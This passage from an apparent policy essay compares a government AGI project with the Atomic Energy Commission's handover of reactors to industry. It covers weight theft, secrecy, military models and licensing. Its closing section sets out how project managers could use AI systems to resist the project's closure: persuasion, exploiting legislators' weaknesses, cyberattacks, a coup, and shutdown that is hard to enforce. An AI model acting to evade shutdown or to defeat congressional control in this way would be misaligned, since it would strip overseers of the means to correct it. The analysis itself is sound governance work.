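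Hosting would also leak some capability, because a customer could collect the model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation. The AEC did not have this problem, since nobody can make enriched uranium by studying electricity from a reactor. The government could watch for unusually large numbers of questions but would have trouble distinguishing imitation from heavy ordinary use.

Congress could eventually allow private ownership of weights under license, as it did with uranium in 1964. This would probably be the most dangerous stage of opening the project, because each new owner would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

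### Public methods, private knowledge

A single AGI project would rely on contractors or former employees of AI companies, who have most of the relevant experience. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks many or even most laboratory employees might end up working on it. When the project ended, they would take years of publicly funded knowledge with them.

The AEC's free patents did not give smaller companies the experience that General Electric and Westinghouse had. The gap would be wider in AI, where the most valuable knowledge may be how to prepare data, which training runs failed, and how to keep thousands of chips working together. Companies often keep such knowledge as trade secrets instead of patenting it.

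A better version of the atomic arrangement would put sharing duties into the original contracts. In exchange for their fees, contractors could agree to document the methods they developed for the project and train other licensees to use them. The government would also have to record what each company brought to the project, because companies would have a fair claim to compensation for their own methods or to their return. Settling these terms after the project had succeeded would be much harder, as the AEC learned when it gave up control of the medical camera.

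Secrecy would be another difficulty. The Manhattan Project included almost everyone in the field when it began, while AI researchers have published openly for decades. Congress would also need to create a new category of secrets for general training methods, and the courts might find that it violated free speech.

Even strict secrecy might not delay rivals for long. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that key ideas would leak from an AGI project too and rivals would remain close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of early nuclear diplomacy Hatz reviews, argue that secrecy can also harm deliberation inside organizations and the trust that cooperation requires.

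The AEC's access permits suggest a sensible first step toward ending such secrecy. Well before the license law took effect, the government could clear employees of prospective licensees to study the project's methods, so that outside companies could prepare. But this information would be more powerful than a reactor report, because a developer with enough chips could try a new training method almost immediately, while a company that read about a reactor still needed steel, fuel and several years of construction.

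### Keeping the military models

A bomb was a distinct object that no business needed, but military AI is harder to separate from commercial AI. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help someone repair the software or attack it. The government could keep for itself any models it had trained on secret military data or stripped of safeguards, and license more restricted versions to companies. But if a company held the weights of a restricted version, its employees or a thief could remove many of the restrictions.

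The boundary would also move, because a level of skill in cyberattack that seems exceptional one year may be common the next. The atomic energy law could rely on the gap in enrichment between reactor fuel and weapons material, which has stayed wide since the 1950s. Congress would have to let an agency revise the line, much as section 51 let the AEC add new substances to the class of special nuclear material. The agency would also need the power to remove capabilities from the military exception as they spread, or the exception could grow to include most of the industry.

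Government custody would not always mean more caution. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract after insisting on limits related to autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which courts have called unlawful. If the same department controlled the only advanced models, no separate company could refuse.

### Copies that nobody can recall

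The AEC could recall fuel from a licensee, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nobody can "unrelease" model weights after a theft. Even if an agency revoked a company's permission to use the weights, it could never be sure that every copy was gone.

A theft of weights might also be harder to notice. The uranium missing from the fuel plant at Apollo, Pennsylvania, showed up as a shortage in the accounts, but someone who copies weights leaves the original in place. Copying the trillion-weight model in the earlier example would take about 13 minutes at a network speed of 10 billion bits a second.

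The risk rises quickly with the number of licensees. Assume, for illustration, that each organization with the weights has a 2 percent chance of losing them to a thief each year, and that the risks are independent:

**Chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^(number of holders × years)**

| Organizations holding the weights | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
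| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% |

The 2 percent figure is an assumption, and real risks would not be independent, because a thief might use the same weakness against several companies. The calculation still shows a conflict that hardly arose with reactors. Congress would want many licensees to increase competition, but a single theft could give outsiders the whole model. A small group of well-protected companies would be safer but have much more market power.

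This gives the government a strong reason to open the project in stages. Companies could start with access to hosted models, then train their own on supervised computers, and receive weights only when the government was willing to treat them as effectively public. Once companies had the weights, licensing possession would do little except delay their spread. Atoms for Peace shows the danger of reversing this order, because it spread separation chemistry before reliable inspections existed.

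### Companies that would not need persuading

The AEC had to coax companies into building reactors, but AI companies already spend their own money on developing AI. After a period of government monopoly, they would probably want to return to the field as soon as they could.

This would make part of the government's task easier. It would not have to subsidize demonstration projects, and it could demand safety measures in return for a license that companies badly wanted. There might also be several experienced applicants, whereas in 1954 only two reactor manufacturers had a large lead. A long project could reduce this advantage, because investors would move their money elsewhere and teams that once competed would work for the same employer.

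Eager applicants would put more pressure on the licensing agency, however. In the 1950s the AEC had reason to be lenient with companies because it feared they would abandon nuclear power. An AGI agency might instead issue licenses too early because applicants would have large profits at stake and a good argument that each month of delay kept useful products from the public.

If AI companies demanded protection from liability for a catastrophe before going ahead, as the reactor companies did, Congress would learn something about the risks they saw. It could use the Price-Anderson Act as a starting point, but it would lack even rough physical estimates like those in WASH-740, because harm from a copied model has no obvious geographic limit.

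### Less pressure from abroad

Foreign competition made the old secrets less valuable and gave Congress a reason to hurry, though it did not start the move toward private reactors.

A successful AGI project might never face such pressure. Its purpose would probably be to get ahead of China, and if AI systems then improved themselves, a small lead might become very large. The government would have fewer foreign competitors to fear and less reason to allow domestic ones. The government might also face little financial pressure. Eisenhower wanted companies to share the cost of reactors, but a government with the only advanced AI could sell the AI's services and might come to depend on the income.

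If China remained close behind, officials might license companies to make faster progress, or they might tighten control because every private laboratory would be another target for spies. Both reactions occurred with nuclear energy. The first Soviet bomb delayed civilian reactors, and the later competition over power stations encouraged them. An AGI race would be about military and commercial power at the same time, so the period of tight control could easily last longer than it did for nuclear energy.

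Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the haste of their work on exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress. She wants a body separate from the AGI project to study foreign AI, because project managers who wanted to move faster would gain by overstating the competition. This body would also matter when Congress considered ending the monopoly, since managers could use a frightening estimate to argue that they needed more time.

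Allies could supply some of the missing pressure. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would have participating countries regulate advanced AI at home and share its benefits, while withholding chips from countries that did not take part. Countries that accepted restrictions in return for access would have grounds to complain if the United States never provided it, but they would have limited influence without comparable technology of their own. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch plan partly because it appeared to preserve an American advantage, and other countries might see a permanent AGI project the same way.

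### A project that might resist its own closure

The AEC itself had asked for private reactors, and no one could practically have used the agency or its reactors to defy Congress.

The managers of an AGI project might have such means. They would control systems that could write persuasive arguments, analyze every legislator's weaknesses, or attack computer networks, perhaps better than anyone outside the project. They would also understand the technology far better than Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal coup among the crises the project should prepare for, and suggests that stopping one could require an emergency shutdown or military force.

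This danger depends on how capable the systems become and how many people must cooperate to use them. A project whose models still needed thousands of employees and regular public funding would resemble the AEC in this respect. If a few managers could run it with AI doing most of the work, Congress would lose two of its usual sources of influence, its control of the budget and the willingness of employees to object on grounds of conscience.

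Even without a coup, managers could preserve the project's monopoly by postponing a decision. The AEC never made its finding of practical value, and this did little harm only because it could issue research licenses instead. A similar rule requiring the AGI project to certify that private development was safe could keep the monopoly in place indefinitely.

When it created the project, Congress could reverse the burden by having the project's legal authority expire on a fixed date unless both houses voted to renew it. Before that date, an outside body would report on whether companies could take over parts of the work. Lawmakers would have the most freedom to write such terms at the start. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe found that the atomic bomb made unusually ambitious proposals politically possible only from about 1944 to 1951. A fixed date might force a decision too early or tempt managers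 to take risks before the authority expired, but Congress could extend it.

Someone would still have to enforce an expiry date. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends disconnecting the project's data centers from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote shutdown switch. In her plan, even the President would have to order a halt through a designated person inside the project. Congress would be in an even weaker position unless it had its own inspectors at the site to check whether the machines had stopped.
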